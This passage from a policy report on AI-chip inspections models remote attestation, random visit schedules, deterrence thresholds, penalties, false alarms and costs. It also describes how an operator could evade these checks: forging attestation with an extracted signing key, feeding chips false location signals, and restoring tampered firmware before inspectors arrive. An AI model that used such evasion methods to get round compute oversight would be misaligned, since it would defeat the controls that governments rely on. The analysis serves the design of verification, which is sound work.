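The weak point is the chip's own security. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to protect AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for AI chips with a built-in identity, secure key storage and the ability to attest to their software. They note that current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, code verification depends on a protected area of the server's main processor instead of the AI chip. Manufacturers also leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against, although the operator of a governed chip has years of physical access to it.

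An operator that extracts a chip's signing key can answer every remote check correctly while the chip runs whatever the operator likes. More frequent checks do not help, because the operator can answer them all with the same key. A firmware check also cannot detect tampering that leaves the firmware unchanged, such as using a device to feed the chip false location signals.

Separate equipment could make forgery harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe network taps and power sensors, some of which could work with existing chips, that inspectors could query without relying on the chip. But they expect that states could probably circumvent both the on-chip features and the external devices until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

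Remote checks are therefore a useful addition to physical visits but a poor replacement for them. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that the operator can forge its replies, and that the remote checks catch it if it can't. Four physical visits a year catch it with a probability of 49%. If the forgery does not also fool the physical examination, the two together give a chance of about 75%:

1 − 0.50 × 0.51 ≈ 0.75.

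Inspectors can also use each method to test the other. During a visit, they can send remote checks to the chips in front of them and compare the replies with what they find. If the reply from a chip with altered firmware indicates that the firmware is intact, the inspectors have found both the tampering and the forged reply.

A failed remote check may alert the operator that inspectors are coming, so a failure should automatically freeze work at the site. Chips that haven't been tampered with will sometimes fail too, for example because they are restarting, so the inspecting body could repeat the check within minutes and lift the freeze if the chip passes. Because the operator could use those minutes to restore the original firmware, inspectors should record every failure and look for chips that fail unusually often.

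## How often to inspect: detecting a violation and deterring one

A constant-hazard schedule specifies how to draw inspection dates, but the number of visits depends on their purpose. An inspecting body may want to detect tampering before breakout with some chosen probability, or it may want to deter operators from starting by making tampering not worth the risk. Deterrence often needs far fewer visits, but it works only if the operator expects a penalty and cares about it.

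### Catching a run before it finishes

On a constant-hazard schedule, the chance of detection is 1 − e<sup>−*λdL*</sup>. To reach a chosen probability *P*, the inspecting body therefore needs a visit rate of

*λ* = −ln(1 − *P*) / (*dL*).

Suppose each visit has a 90% chance of detecting the tampering (*d* = 0.9). In the running example, *L* is about 60 days. A 90% chance of catching the run then takes about 15.6 visits a year, a 50% chance takes 4.7, and a 20% chance takes 1.5. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% takes another 15.6 visits a year.

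The IAEA's goals for nuclear safeguards give some guidance on what to aim for. They specify an amount, a time and a probability of detection. The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly the least material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The time is the "detection time", which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The probabilities usually quoted for the agency's sampling plans are 90% for "high", 50% for "medium" and 20% for "low". Anyone who wants to copy these figures should check the current definitions in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

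These percentages describe how likely inspectors are to notice missing material when they check a store. Missing material is usually a persistent violation, so the percentages do not carry over directly to reversible chip tampering. There, a 90% chance at each visit is only *d*, the chance of detection if the visit falls during the tampering. With four visits a year, it gives a 45% chance of catching the 60-day run.

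The detection probability inspectors achieve can also differ from the target. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a model, built by researchers from the IAEA and several US institutions, that estimates the probability achieved in practice. The model accounts for how many items inspectors measured and how accurate their instruments are. A chip regime would need a similar check on *d*, since all the visit rates here are inversely proportional to it.

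### Making tampering unprofitable

Let *G* be what the operator gains by finishing the forbidden run undetected and *F* what it loses if inspectors catch it first, both compared with obeying the rules. If the chance of being caught is *P*, tampering brings the operator, on average,

(1 − *P*) × *G* − *P* × *F*.

This is negative when *P* is greater than

*G* / (*G* + *F*),

which is the deterrence threshold. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties, stated as an upper limit on the chance of missing a violation.

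Putting the threshold into the formula for the visit rate gives

*λ* = ln(1 + *G*/*F*) / (*dT*).

The table applies it to the 60-day run, again with *d* = 0.9.

| Loss if caught | Deterrence threshold | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the gain | 90% | 15.6 |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 10.9 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 4.7 |
| Four times the gain | 20% | 1.5 |
| Ten times the gain | 9% | 0.6 |

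The operator would break even at these rates, so a real regime should inspect somewhat more often. The rates also rise as breakout time falls. If chips that were three times as fast shortened the run to 20 days, each figure in the last column would triple.

A test with a 50% chance of being unable to detect the operator's technique at all, as in the earlier example, weakens deterrence more, because it keeps *P* below 50% however many visits there are. No number of visits can then deter an operator that stands to lose only as much as it gains. An operator that stands to lose four times as much as it gains can still be deterred, but this takes 3.5 visits a year instead of 1.5.

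### Gains that build up day by day

Some violations pay a little every day instead of all at the end. A company might defeat a cap on its chips' use and rent out the extra computing, for example. If it earns *g* a day this way, it also runs a daily risk *λd* of being caught and losing *F*. Tampering stops paying when

*λdF* > *g*.

With four visits a year and *d* = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed about 101 days' earnings. This condition does not depend on the breakout time *T*, so a planner can apply the condition without estimating *T*.

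Avenhaus and Krieger derive a condition of the same form for nuclear stores, in which the operator complies if the penalty exceeds its rate of gain multiplied by the expected time to detection. On a constant-hazard schedule, that expected time is 1/(*λd*), or 101 days here. In their model, a single mid-year visit that always detects an existing violation deters the operator if the penalty exceeds half a year's gain, even though the operator can predict the date. This holds only for violations that persist. If the operator can undo the tampering before a predictable visit, no penalty would deter it.

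### Why announce the rate

These calculations assume that the inspecting body keeps up its visits. It may be tempted to make fewer, because visits cost money and reveal no violations if every operator complies.

In a simple game, a visit always catches a violation, and the operator would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose if caught. The inspecting body loses 1 unit for each visit and 100 units for a violation it misses. It still loses 30 units for a violation it catches, because even then the agreement has failed.

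The operator complies if it expects a visit with a probability above one half. But if the inspecting body is sure of compliance, it saves a unit by staying at home, and then the operator would rather tamper. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomize. The inspecting body visits half the time, and the operator violates with a probability *x* that makes a visit barely worthwhile:

1 + 30*x* = 100*x*, so *x* = 1/70, or about 1.4%.

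The inspecting body's average cost is then about 1.43 units.

Now suppose the inspectors commit beforehand to visiting slightly more than half the time. The operator knows this and is better off complying, so the only remaining cost is a little over 0.5 units for the visits. The number of visits has hardly changed. The gain comes from the commitment, because the operator can no longer hope that the inspectors will visit less often.

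Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel traces it to a 1966 paper by Maschler, in which the inspector uses something like a roulette wheel whose probabilities the other side can verify. Maschler had to assume that an operator who was exactly indifferent between complying and violating would comply. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir justified this assumption in 1991 by arguing that if the operator did anything other than comply, the inspector could announce a very slightly higher probability of inspection and get compliance anyway.

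The inspecting body announces the probability of a visit but not the outcome of the draw. An operator that knows there is a 1.3% chance of a visit each day can see that tampering isn't worth the risk, but it can't tell when to restore its chips. The announcement also has to be believable, because an operator that expects the visits to stop after the next budget cut will discount it. Writing the rate into the agreement, fixing the budget for several years and using the audited draw described earlier would all help.

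According to Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party how they will proceed. Officials have sometimes disliked the models behind this practice because the models treat states that signed an agreement as possible cheats. *Inspector Leadership* (1996) concedes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state could expect from cheating.

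Commitment also changes the effect of heavier penalties. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that in the ordinary equilibrium each side's probability depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. In the game above, the operator's 1.4% probability of tampering follows from the inspecting body's costs, and doubling the operator's penalty would leave it unchanged because inspectors would visit less often. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, attribute this finding to Tsebelis, who applied such games to criminal justice. An inspecting body that has committed itself to a rate cannot cut its visits in response, so a heavier penalty widens the margin by which the operator's expected loss from tampering exceeds its expected gain.

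### When commitment backfires

Leadership produces compliance only if the inspecting body prefers compliance to catching violators. The simplest game in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' paper shows what can go wrong. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violator, loses 1 for visiting someone who complies, and loses 2 for each violation it misses. The other player gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught, so it complies once the chance of a visit exceeds two thirds.

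An inspector that commits to inspecting slightly more than two thirds of the time therefore gets full compliance, with an average payoff of about −0.67. If it commits to slightly less, the other player always violates, and the inspector's gains from catching violations roughly cancel its losses from missing them. Its average payoff is then near zero, which is better for the inspector but worse for everyone the rule was meant to protect. More generally, *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) finds that committing to an enforcement strategy is not always in the enforcer's interest.

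Inspections that deter every violation would bring in no fines, so a body that inspects chips should not depend on fines for its funding or be judged by how much it collects. Avenhaus tells of a Munich city treasurer who complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. That complaint would make sense if the inspections were meant to raise money rather than deter fare evasion.

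### If nobody knows the gains and losses

Calculating the threshold requires values for *G* and *F*. Avenhaus and Krieger noted that nobody had estimated these by 2010, even for nuclear safeguards, and nothing suggests that estimates for AI chips are further along. Accounting might be enough to estimate a company's gain, but a state might value a forbidden model for military reasons that it would never disclose and may not have worked out itself.

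This weakness is serious but less damaging than it looks, because the visit rate depends on the logarithm of 1 + *G*/*F*. If the planner underestimates *G*/*F* by a factor of ten, the shortfall in the running example is at most 15.6 visits a year. The shortfall is much smaller when losses are large compared with gains. For example, a planner who assumes that the loss is ten times the gain, when the two are equal, schedules about four visits a year too few.

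A planner can also start with a visit rate and use the table to find which operators it would deter, without guessing any operator's payoffs. For example, 4.7 visits a year deter any operator that stands to lose at least as much as it gains, and 15.6 deter any that stands to lose at least a ninth as much. Governments can then debate which operators fall outside those limits. This still takes judgment, but it is more manageable than estimating the value of a forbidden model.

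The inspector can also choose the dates without knowing the payoffs. In Avenhaus and Krieger's models, the plan that minimises the time to detection also deters the operator if any available plan can. Similarly, *G* and *F* affect only the rate of a constant-hazard schedule.

### A violator that has nearly finished

Inspections deter an operator mainly at the start of a run. Suppose the operator would gain as much from finishing the run as it would lose from being caught, and inspectors make the 4.7 visits a year that the threshold requires. An operator about to begin faces a 50% chance of being caught. Halfway through, the remaining risk is 29%, and with ten days to go it is 11%. At that point, continuing is worth 78% of the full gain on average, while restoring the chips and abandoning the run is worth nothing.

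A rational operator takes all this into account when deciding whether to start, so the threshold still holds for that decision. But the operator may discover halfway through that the model is more valuable than it expected, or it may acquire a partly trained model that needs only ten more days. Deterring it at that stage by visits alone would take 28 visits a year. Since a partly trained model is easy to copy, planners should perhaps set *T* to the time needed to finish the most advanced one the operator could plausibly obtain.

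Heavier penalties for longer violations would help too. With ten days left and 4.7 visits a year, the loss would have to be about eight times the gain. Von Stengel's proportional penalties are a similar idea, although inspectors would have to prove how long the tampering had lasted.

Records that survive restoration are a better remedy, because the operator can still be caught after the run has ended. If a later review of the network logs has a 50% chance of revealing the run, the operator faces that risk even on its last day. It would already have the model by the time of the review, so the penalty would need to exceed twice the gain to deter it.

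### Penalties proposed for chips

The most specific proposal is to withhold the licences that chips need to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes single-use licences, signed by a regulator, that each allow one chip a set number of clock cycles. If a random inspection finds that chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them. Petrie suggests that the regulator could also delay licences more broadly if a dangerous model were discovered. The same penalty could apply to tampering.

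In the running example, suspending all 10,000 chips at the site for 12 days would deprive the operator of as much ordinary computing as the forbidden run uses. An operator that wants the forbidden model presumably values the run far more than that ordinary computing. If it values the run ten times as much, the suspension has to last 120 days for the loss to equal the gain.

How quickly the penalty takes effect depends on how long each licence lasts. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about eight days. Shorter licences would make the penalty take effect sooner, but the most secure way to record which licences a chip has used takes up permanent memory. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If a chip had room to record 100 licences over five years, each would need to last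 about 18 days.

Operators could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that regulators issue more licences only after they receive proof, signed by the chip, that it has used its old ones.

The larger difficulty is that an operator may have defeated the licence check too. In that case, withholding licences shuts down the 8,000 untampered chips and leaves the 2,000 tampered ones running. Losing the 8,000 chips hurts the operator, so it counts towards *F*, but withholding licences is not a reliable way to stop the run.

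### Penalties that never come

The operator will also ask whether anyone will impose the penalty. A government may not want to punish its largest technology company, and other states may not want to lose trade over a finding they cannot make public. The slow response to Russia's refusal of New START inspections, described earlier, gives operators some reason to doubt that a penalty would follow.

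Let *s* be the chance that the penalty follows a detection. If detection at least ends the run, the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *sF*). For a loss of four times the gain and a one-in-four chance of punishment, this raises the required rate from 1.5 visits a year to 4.7. If nobody stops the run either, the operator loses only when detection and punishment both happen, so *P* has to exceed

*G* / (*s* × (*G* + *F*)).

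That is 80% in the same case, or 10.9 visits a year. If *s* fell below 20%, no number of visits would be enough.

An automatic penalty is therefore more useful than a larger one that a committee has to vote for. Licences are well suited to automatic penalties because the rules could make them lapse after an unresolved finding unless the governing body votes to renew them. Political hesitation would then prolong the penalty instead of preventing it. The objection is that automatic penalties are workable only if the regime makes few mistakes.

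### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes accuse an honest operator, for instance because a technician replaced a damaged part and left marks that look like tampering. This weakens deterrence directly, because obeying the rules no longer guarantees peace. If an honest operator loses *C* to false alarms on average over the 60 days, the threshold rises to

(*G* + *C*) / (*G* + *F*).

If the gain and loss are equal and *C* is a tenth of the gain, the required detection probability rises from 50% to 55%, and the required inspection rate rises from 4.7 to 5.4 visits a year. The extra visits cause more false alarms, which raise *C* again.

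The 2011 finding by Avenhaus and Krieger that planners can ignore false alarms concerned only the choice of dates. Their own condition for compliance shows a larger effect on penalties. In the numerical example described earlier, with two visits a year that each miss half of all violations, false alarms raise the penalty that secures compliance from 6 months' gain to 7.5. (The paper prints a lower figure because of an arithmetic slip.)

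False alarms also make governments reluctant to punish anyone. With 100 sites, 4.7 visits to each per year, and a 1% chance of a false alarm per visit, inspectors would raise 4.7 false alarms a year. If one site attempted the forbidden run once a year, they would catch it only every other year, so more than nine accusations in ten would be wrong. After a few false accusations, *s* would probably be close to zero.

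A second examination largely solves this if it is independent of the first. Inspectors could seal the suspect chips at once and send some to a laboratory. If the laboratory also has a 1% chance of a false alarm and recognises 90% of real tampering, confirmed false alarms drop to about one every 21 years. The chance of catching the run falls only from 50% to 46%, with about ten correct findings for each wrong one. The examinations would not be independent if they shared a weakness, such as a list of suspicious marks that includes traces of ordinary repairs.

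The inspecting body can often also choose how sensitive its test is. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. In Avenhaus's leadership model, where the inspector commits to an announced policy, the best policy is the test with the fewest false alarms that still makes compliance worthwhile. A more sensitive test would only burden honest operators. Without that commitment, some violation remains in equilibrium in his model even if visits are free, because false alarms alone give the inspector a reason not to visit.

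### A state that accepts being caught

Some violators will not care about the threshold. A state that believes the forbidden model would give it a decisive military advantage may accept any penalty that others can impose afterwards. Raising *F* will not deter such a state. Other governments have to stop the run before it finishes, so inspectors must detect it early enough to leave them time to respond.

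If the response takes *R* days, only a detection in the first *T* − *R* days of the run is of any use. For a 90% chance of stopping the 60-day run in time, the required rate is

*λ* = ln(10) / (*d* × (*T* − *R*)).

If governments respond immediately, 15.6 visits a year are needed, as before. A week's delay raises this to 17.6, a month's to 31, and 45 days' to 62. If governments need 60 days or more, no visit rate is high enough. The longer delays are plausible, given Avenhaus and Krieger's doubts about how fast governments would react.

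Cutting the response time is therefore often cheaper than adding visits. Shortening it from a month to a week saves about 13 visits per site each year. An agreement could authorise inspectors to order a shutdown as soon as a finding is confirmed and leave diplomacy until afterwards, but this puts pressure on the laboratory, whose work counts towards *R*.

A state that has decided to go ahead may ignore the order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that data centres could probably be shut down after a violation without much collateral damage, and it does not require them to be far from cities. It is much less certain that other states would use force against a nuclear power's data centre. If they would not, more frequent inspections can warn them earlier about the forbidden model but cannot prevent it.

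## What short-notice inspections cost, and three plans compared

The visit rates calculated so far range from less than one to 62 visits per site per year, so the price of each visit matters a great deal. Nobody appears to have inspected AI chips for tampering, so any cost estimate has to combine figures from nuclear inspections with assumptions.

### What the inspectorate pays

In 2023, the IAEA spent 14,302 days on 3,136 field verifications, or about 4.6 days each. In 2025, it made nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 sites (elbalad.news, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*), or about two per site. About 275 of its roughly 870 safeguards staff are regularly deployed inspectors. If the 14,302 days count each inspector's days separately, an inspector averages about 52 days a year in the field.

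The cost of a visit is harder to estimate. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) gives a figure of roughly $250 million, which could be either the agency's whole annual budget or the 45% of it that the United States and China owe. In the second case, the whole budget would be about $555 million. Dividing the budget by 3,000 verifications gives either $83,000 or $185,000 per verification. Both figures are too high because the budget also pays for work on reactor safety, medicine and agriculture.

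Random dates raise staff costs because inspectors have to be ready every day. Suppose ten data centres share inspectors, and each visit occupies a team of four for three days. An inspector costs $200,000 a year and works 220 days. If the dates are known, seven inspectors can visit every site monthly. If the dates are random, keeping one team of four ready every day takes between six and seven people. An average of twelve visits a year to each site requires three teams, or 20 inspectors, and even then all three teams would already be on visits on about 6% of the dates drawn. Six visits a year require two teams, or 14 inspectors.

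Travel might cost $20,000 per visit. A regional office near the data centres would save most of that cost and cut each visit to a day, so two teams could make the twelve visits a year that would otherwise need three teams. This would save about $1.2 million a year in salaries across the ten sites. The drawback is that operators would know where to watch for inspectors setting out.

Visas cost little beyond the paperwork if they last for years. Wasted trips are also fairly cheap. If a fire or power cut prevents one examination in ten, the inspectorate wastes about $24,000 a year on travel to a site it visits twelve times a year. Phoning ahead would avoid these trips, but it would also warn the site that inspectors were coming.

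### What the operator pays

The operator's main cost is lost rent from idle chips. Rents vary with chip type and contract length, but at a round $3 per chip-hour, the operator would earn about $263 million a year from the 10,000 chips in the running example and lose $72 for each day a chip is idle. Escorts cost much less, perhaps $10,000 per visit for ten staff.

The number of idle chips depends on how the examination works. Baker assumed, to be cautious, that examining one chip would take 100 out of use for a day. Examining 50 chips would cost the operator $360,000, as much as closing the whole site for 12 hours. If each examination took only one eight-chip server out of use for a day, the cost would be about $29,000.

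A large training job can make the interruption worse, because its chips run in sync and removing one may stop them all. Normally the operator could switch to a spare chip and restart from the last saved point. A freeze order forbids restarts until the inspectors finish, so if the job occupies the whole site, the operator would lose $30,000 for every hour of the examination.

Each plan below has a low estimate, based on one server per chip examined plus any time lost to a freeze, and a high estimate, based on Baker's assumption.

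### Costs that are hard to price

Visits may expose the operator's trade secrets or a state's military work. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The risk of leaking an AI model may be harder to accept, since a thief could copy the model and use it at once. Each visit also gives the operator another chance to see which marks the inspectors look for, which may help it improve its tampering.

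Safety rules add to the cost of an inspection without making it more thorough. In 2021, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,600 days in the field and another 2,135 in quarantine, about 15% extra, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. A data centre's safety rules would probably add less than pandemic rules did, but inspectors would still need electrical safety training before they could work near an open rack.

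Political conflict can stop nearly all inspections. Iran has allowed almost none since the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*, which mentions only the Bushehr power station as an exception. The Korea Times reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors remain ready to return, so the agency presumably still pays to keep them available.

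The states under inspection could also leave a chip inspectorate short of money. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it soon received significant payments. The Korea Times attributes the shortfall to late payment by the wealthiest members and reports that the United States and China have increasingly failed to pay on time. Those two countries would presumably also host many of the chips under inspection. If they could withhold enough money from the inspectorate, they could lower the visit rate without breaking any rule about access.

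### Few large visits or many small ones

In the cost model of Avenhaus and Krieger, each visit has a fixed cost, and each item checked adds to it. If *a* is the fixed cost, *b* the cost per item, *k* the number of visits and *m* the number of items per visit, the yearly cost is

*k* × (*a* + *b* × *m*).

In their fuel store example, described earlier, a single large visit is then cheapest whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Detecting a violation within six months on average costs *a* + 84*b* with one visit, 2*a* + 100*b* with two and 3*a* + 138*b* with three.

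If tampering can be undone, however, inspectors have to arrive while the chips are still tampered with. Suppose that inspectors can examine 240 chips a year at the example data centre and that their test is perfect. They come on random dates with two hours' notice, so 1,900 of the 2,000 tampered chips are still in that state when they begin.

| Visits a year | Chips examined per visit | Detection probability per visit | Chance of catching the 60-day run |
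|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | nearly 100% | 15% |
| 4 | 60 | nearly 100% | 48% |
| 12 | 20 | 98.5% | 86% |
| 24 | 10 | 88% | 97% |

The fixed cost *a* still limits how far to go in this direction. For a given chance of catching the run, the cheapest plan minimises (*a* + *b* × *m*)/*d*. If the fixed cost of a visit equals the cost of ten checks, the best sample is seven chips, and if it equals the cost of a hundred checks, the best sample is 15. A weaker test requires a larger sample. If the test detects only one tampered chip in five and the fixed cost is again a hundred checks, the best sample is about 50.

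### From one site to all of them

In 2023, Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine worldwide for a 90% chance of detecting a violation. He assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, which he considered very conservative, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA examined about 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear material, plus 25,000 seals.

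Baker also compared the output lost to inspections of nuclear energy facilities and AI chips. If each nuclear energy facility lost two days of production a year to inspections, the loss would be about 0.002% of gross world product. For chips he estimated 0.006%, on the deliberately extreme assumption that AI chips produced the entire world's output. He warned that these were extremely rough approximations.

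Baker's method calculates the sample size with a formula like Shavit's, where *q* is the violation's share of the world's chips, and multiplies that size by the number of examination rounds a year. With a smaller, illustrative stock of 20 million chips, the violations Baker considers would need far fewer examinations, about 460 to 4,600 a year.

That still assumes the violation lasts a year. For the 60-day run on 2,000 chips, inspectors need about 23,000 examinations per round and about six rounds a year, or about 140,000 examinations a year.

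Inspectors would have to check those 140,000 chips at random times all over the world, so almost every chip would need a separate trip. Inspecting site by site reduces the travel but leaves few inspectors for each site. If the 20 million chips were in 2,000 sites of 10,000 each, a 90% chance of catching the run at any site would take about 28,000 visits a year, more than nine times as many as the IAEA makes. An inspectorate of ordinary size would therefore have to concentrate on the most worrying sites or rely on penalties that deter cheating even when visits are less frequent.

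### Three plans for the example data centre

Consider three ways of inspecting the site with 10,000 chips:

- **Monthly plan:** inspectors come every month on a known date and examine 50 chips.
- **24-hour plan:** inspectors come on random dates, 12 times a year on average, with 24 hours' notice. They examine 50 chips.
- **Two-hour plan:** inspectors come on random dates, six times a year on average, with two hours' notice and a freeze order. They examine 20 chips.

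The 24-hour and two-hour plans both have a 98.5% chance of detecting the tampering on each visit. The two-hour plan needs fewer examinations to reach that chance because more tampered chips are left to find. The yearly costs below assume that examining each chip takes five minutes.

| Plan | Inspectorate | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $0.4 million | $0.5–4.4 million | $0.8–4.8 million |
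| 24-hour | $0.6 million | $0.5–4.4 million | $1.1–5.1 million |
| Two-hour | $0.4 million | $0.4–0.9 million | $0.8–1.3 million |

Even the highest total is about 2% of what the site earns in rent. The low estimate for the two-hour plan is the least certain, because it uses the five minutes allowed for checking a seal, and checking a chip may take longer. Each extra hour per visit would add $180,000 a year.

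The inspectorate's costs also leave out support staff. The IAEA has about two other safeguards employees for every inspector. At the same ratio, the monthly plan would cost about $0.3 million more, the 24-hour plan $0.9 million more and the two-hour plan $0.6 million more. The two-hour plan would then cost the inspectorate about $167,000 per visit, which is within the rough range for the IAEA.

We can compare the plans against three kinds of operator. One uses 2,000 chips for 60 days. A patient one tampers with only as many chips as it can restore during the notice period. A hurried one tampers with all 10,000, which cuts the run to 12 days but takes more than eight days to set up.

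| Plan | 2,000 chips caught before breakout | Patient operator | Hurried operator caught before breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0% | never caught | 0% |
| 24-hour | 86% | never caught | 49% |
| Two-hour | 62% | no safe option if the freeze holds | 28% |

The monthly plan does not deter operators who can restore the chips before the next visit. Even the hurried operator can set up, finish its run and restore all 10,000 chips in under 29 days.

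The 24-hour plan has the best result in the first column, but an operator that sees the plan will choose to be patient. It can tamper with 1,200 chips, restore them whenever a notice arrives, and finish in about 110 days, including the interruptions. No penalty deters it, because its chance of being caught is zero, and more visits would only delay it further.

Under the two-hour plan, the operator does better to finish quickly than to run slowly on a few chips. If the freeze fails, the operator can always hide 100 chips, but the run then takes more than three years. If the freeze holds, even a run on 100 chips lasts so long that it has a 97% chance of detection. A 28% chance of being caught deters the operator only if it would lose at least 2.5 times what it would gain. For the run on 2,000 chips, a loss of 0.6 times the gain is enough.

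To hurry, the operator would have to turn away its customers for weeks, which they would surely notice. If that seems too weak a safeguard, the inspectorate could double the two-hour plan to 12 visits a year. This would raise the chance of catching the hurried operator to 49%, so a loss slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter it. The total cost would be $1.5–2.5 million a year, before support staff. This seems a better use of money than the 24-hour plan, which has the same number of visits but does nothing to stop the patient operator.

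Whether this is affordable at many sites depends on who pays. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS, the US export control agency, for fiscal 2027. At 200 sites of this size, the six-visit version of the two-hour plan would cost the inspectorate about $80 million a year, or 18% of that request. With support staff, it would cost about $200 million, or 45%. BIS has many other rules to enforce, and Avellar and Grunewald expect its resource gap to remain even if it gets the requested funding. They would reserve on-site inspections, which BIS or accredited private auditors could carry out, for high-risk exports.

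### If restoration is faster or slower

The ranking depends on how quickly the operator can restore its chips. The table varies only the time needed to restore 2,000 of them. Its last column gives the shortest run that the 24-hour plan can never catch.

| Restoration time | 24-hour plan | Two-hour plan, freeze holds | Two-hour plan, freeze fails | Shortest run safe from the 24-hour plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
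| 1 week | 86% | 62% | 62% | 420 days |
| 40 hours | 86% | 62% | 62% | 100 days |
| 20 hours | 0% | 62% | 62% | 50 days |
| 3 hours | 0% | 62% | 52% | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 0% | 62% | 0% | 12 days |

Slow restoration of tampered chips favours the 24-hour plan. If restoring 2,000 chips takes more than about six days, a violator that wants its model within a year can't rely on using only the chips it could restore in 24 hours, because training on so few would take more than a year. The plan's 12 visits then catch more violators than the two-hour plan's six, and operators are likely to object less to a day's notice. Cost may still count against the 24-hour plan, since its high estimate is nearly four times the two-hour plan's.

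If the operator needs between two and 24 hours to undo the tampering, only the two-hour plan can catch the run on 2,000 chips. If the operator needs less than two hours, catching the run depends on the freeze. With a 50% chance that the operator can secretly break the freeze, the chance of catching the run falls to 31%. More visits can raise this to 50% at most, so spare money should go into recorders and seals first.

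Monthly visits on known dates achieve nothing in any of these cases. One or two a year may still be worthwhile for catching smuggled chips and broken seals, but the other ten or so add little.

### Returns, remote checks and permanent inspectors

Asking the operator to send in chips avoids the inspectors' travel. If shipping a chip both ways costs $1,000 and the chip is away for a week, sending it in costs about $1,500 in total. Sending in 120 chips a year, the number examined under the two-hour plan, would cost about $180,000. This estimate leaves out the cost of the secure storage and trained staff that Avellar and Grunewald say US diplomatic posts would need. They also suggest lending the owner a replacement from a reserve of chips, which would reduce the owner's losses while the chip is away. But sending in chips gives no protection against reversible tampering if the operator can restore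 each requested chip before shipping it.

Remote checks are cheaper still. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that location checks, which time a chip's replies to servers at known places, would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers. Split among 200 sites of 10,000 chips each, the servers would cost $12,500–62,500 a year per site. Random firmware checks would probably cost about as much, since they also consist of brief messages, but nobody appears to have priced them. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their electricity, which could provide another cheap check. Inspectors could not tell AI training from other heavy computing by power use alone, though, so the readings would mainly give them a reason to investigate further.

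Keeping two inspectors at a site around the clock takes about ten people and costs $2 million a year. If the inspectors examine two randomly chosen chips a day at unpredictable times, with a perfect test, they are almost certain to catch the run on 2,000 chips unless the operator can restore chips while the inspectors walk to the rack. Idle chips would add $0.4 million to $5.3 million a year to that cost.

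That is expensive for a site of 10,000 chips, but the staff cost hardly depends on its size. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same ten people would cost less than 0.1% of the rent. Permanent inspectors therefore make the most sense at the few largest data centres, with random visits for the rest.

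## Checking that visits come as a surprise: evidence and tests

The detection probabilities for random visits assume that the operator cannot tell when inspectors will come. But it may find out through a leak, a travel booking or a pattern in past visits. Studies of air pollution and restaurants show how people use such knowledge and suggest how an inspectorate could check whether its own visits still come as a surprise.

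### Air pollution on days without monitoring

US counties must keep particulate pollution, such as airborne dust and soot, below national limits. Many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year at a time. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013.

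The satellite detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when it had been far below the limit.

Several checks suggest that the schedule caused the gap. The gap did not appear around sites that monitor every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. Where a monitoring site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days, much as a chip operator might pause a forbidden run for an inspection.

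Zou also found that on monitored days, local governments were about 10% more likely to begin an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less. The gap tended to be large where many people worked in wood product manufacturing, an industry that runs at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production by a day. Such a shift would be costly for power plants, which often run around the clock.

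The satellite passes once a day and measures the air over a square ten kilometres wide, so it cannot identify who cut back. The average gap is also a poor guide to the size of the problem for chips, because one operator can restore every chip it has tampered with, while no single polluter controls a county's air.

Zou considers drawing random dates at the start of each year, but he doubts that they would stay hidden from local polluters. Monitoring every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, which is not statistically significant.

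The nursing home study described earlier shows that people can also predict inspections that nobody announces.

### Restaurants with an hour's warning

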